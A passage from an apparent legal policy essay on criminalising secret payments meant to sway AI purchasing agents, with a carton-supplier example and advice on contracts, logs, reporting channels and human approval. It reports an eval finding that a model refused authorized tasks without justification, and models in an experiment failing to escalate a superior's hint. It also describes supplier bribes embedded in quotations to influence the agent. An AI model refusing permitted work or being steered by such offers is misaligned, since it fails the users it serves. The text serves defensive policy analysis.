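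A 5% volume discount on orders above 200,000 cartons is exempt because it goes to the chain as a term of the sale. Loyalty points are exempt for the same reason, unless they go to the provider's account without the chain's agreement.

A disclosed commission is lawful if everyone in the chain understood it. Suppose the provider falsely assures the supplier in writing that the provider's customers have agreed to a 2% commission. If the supplier believed the assurance, it would lack the knowledge the offense requires, but the provider would be guilty if it took the money.

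### Is a new crime necessary?

The chain already has some civil remedies, including triple damages under section 2(c) of the Robinson-Patman Act. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits alone would keep companies loyal, because users cannot see when an agent steers them and usually lose little each time. That argument is weaker for a business that lost $40,000 on one order. Criminal authorities may also struggle to find payments that the customer never noticed, but they can get search warrants and charge someone for an offer that caused no loss.

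Better software may prevent some of these offers from working. Desai argues that modern software engineering, particularly the division of work between client and server programs, can address several agency problems more strongly than the law does when agents are people. Similarly, the chain could accept quotations only through a form with fields for price, quantity and delivery date. With no space for free text, the promise of $25,000 would never reach the model. But a form would not help in version B, because the provider controls the agent's instructions.

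The risk to legitimate marketing is a stronger objection. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the line between persuasion, advertising and improper interference with agents may be hard to administer. If a mistake could lead to prosecution, cautious suppliers might withdraw lawful discounts. The exemption for terms of sale and the knowledge requirement should reduce that risk, and a legislature could begin by making the offence a misdemeanour. It could also reasonably wait for a real case, because until then it would be guessing how suppliers will behave.

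A general duty of loyalty may be too vague to enforce. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that an agent's honest mistake about what a user wants may be hard to distinguish from favouritism, and that reliable records of why an agent acted are not yet available.

Testing can make the duty more concrete, up to a point. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, which tests AI agents against legal duties in 47 scenarios, found that a model sometimes refused tasks it was authorized to perform, citing concerns the scenario did not justify. An agent can therefore fail its user by being too cautious as well as by being disloyal.

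These are good reasons not to criminalise falling short of a user's best interests, but they are much weaker objections to a ban on secret payments. Bank records can show whether the provider took the supplier's $25,000, so nobody has to work out why the model picked the cartons. It is probably best to create a narrow offence like the one above and leave the broader duty of loyalty to civil law.

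*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents and require agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal orders. The paper presents this as a complement to holding developers and users liable.

Today, a law-following carton agent would have no clear reason to reject the supplier's promise, because existing law probably doesn't forbid it. If a legislature adopted the new offence, designing agents to follow the law would be most useful on the seller's side, where a law-following AI sales agent should refuse to write the promise.

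### What a business can do now

The chain can write a ban on undisclosed payments into its contract with the provider. The provider would promise to choose suppliers on the chain's behalf and under its instructions, to accept nothing from them without the chain's written consent, and to hand over anything it received. If the provider then took the $25,000, these terms would help prove that the chain had not consented and that the provider knew the rule. They would also be evidence of a fiduciary relationship, though a court would still look at what the provider actually did.

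A similar term for suppliers could close much of the gap in version D. The chain could require suppliers to declare in every quotation that they have offered nothing to the chain's staff, its provider or its purchasing software. A supplier that promised the agent $25,000 would then have to omit the declaration or lie. If the chain's system rejects quotations without the declaration, the lie is capable of influencing the sale. The term would supply the false statement and the materiality that a wire fraud charge otherwise lacks when the supplier intends to pay the $25,000. The defence would argue that the promise was visible in the same quotation, but the chain required the declaration because it did not expect anyone to read every quotation.

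The provider should also regularly send a named manager a list of the suppliers that pay it, the amounts, and how the payments affect the agent's choices. An accurate list helps establish what the chain knew and agreed to. A list that leaves out the carton supplier is a specific, dated false statement, which matters when the provider was honest at the start of the contract and began taking money later.

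Logs provide the evidence needed to replay the agent's decision and test whether the inducement changed the purchase. The chain should keep its own copies of the quotations as received, the agent's instructions, the model version and any wallet transactions. It should also record every change to the settings under a named account, to help identify who acted on a payment. It should keep these records for at least five years, the usual federal time limit for bringing charges.

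The agent also needs a way to report a bribe offer. The chain could let it hold an order and send the quotation to someone outside the purchasing department. Some models in Wang's auditing experiment never escalated a hint from the boss, so the chain should test the channel with fake offers, including some that appear to come from its own managers.

A report preserves proof of the offer and its date. If the chain tells the supplier that such offers are forbidden and the supplier makes another, the supplier will struggle to claim that the offer was a joke or left over from a template. But someone must act on the report, because if a manager learns of the offer and lets the order go ahead, the supplier can argue that the chain consented.

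Finally, a person should approve orders above a set value. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring can keep up with agents that work so fast and at such scale, so the chain should reserve human approval for purchases where an error would be expensive. The limit should apply to each supplier's monthly total as well as to single orders. Otherwise, a dishonest supplier can keep each order below the limit, as the vendor in the Indian example did forty times.

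When a manager approves the agent's recommendation, the prosecutor has a human decision-maker who can testify about what they relied on and whether the truth would have changed their mind. That testimony helps little if the manager saw only the recommendation. For the carton order, the approval screen should show the rival's price of $10.00, any payment to the provider, and the supplier's original quotation.
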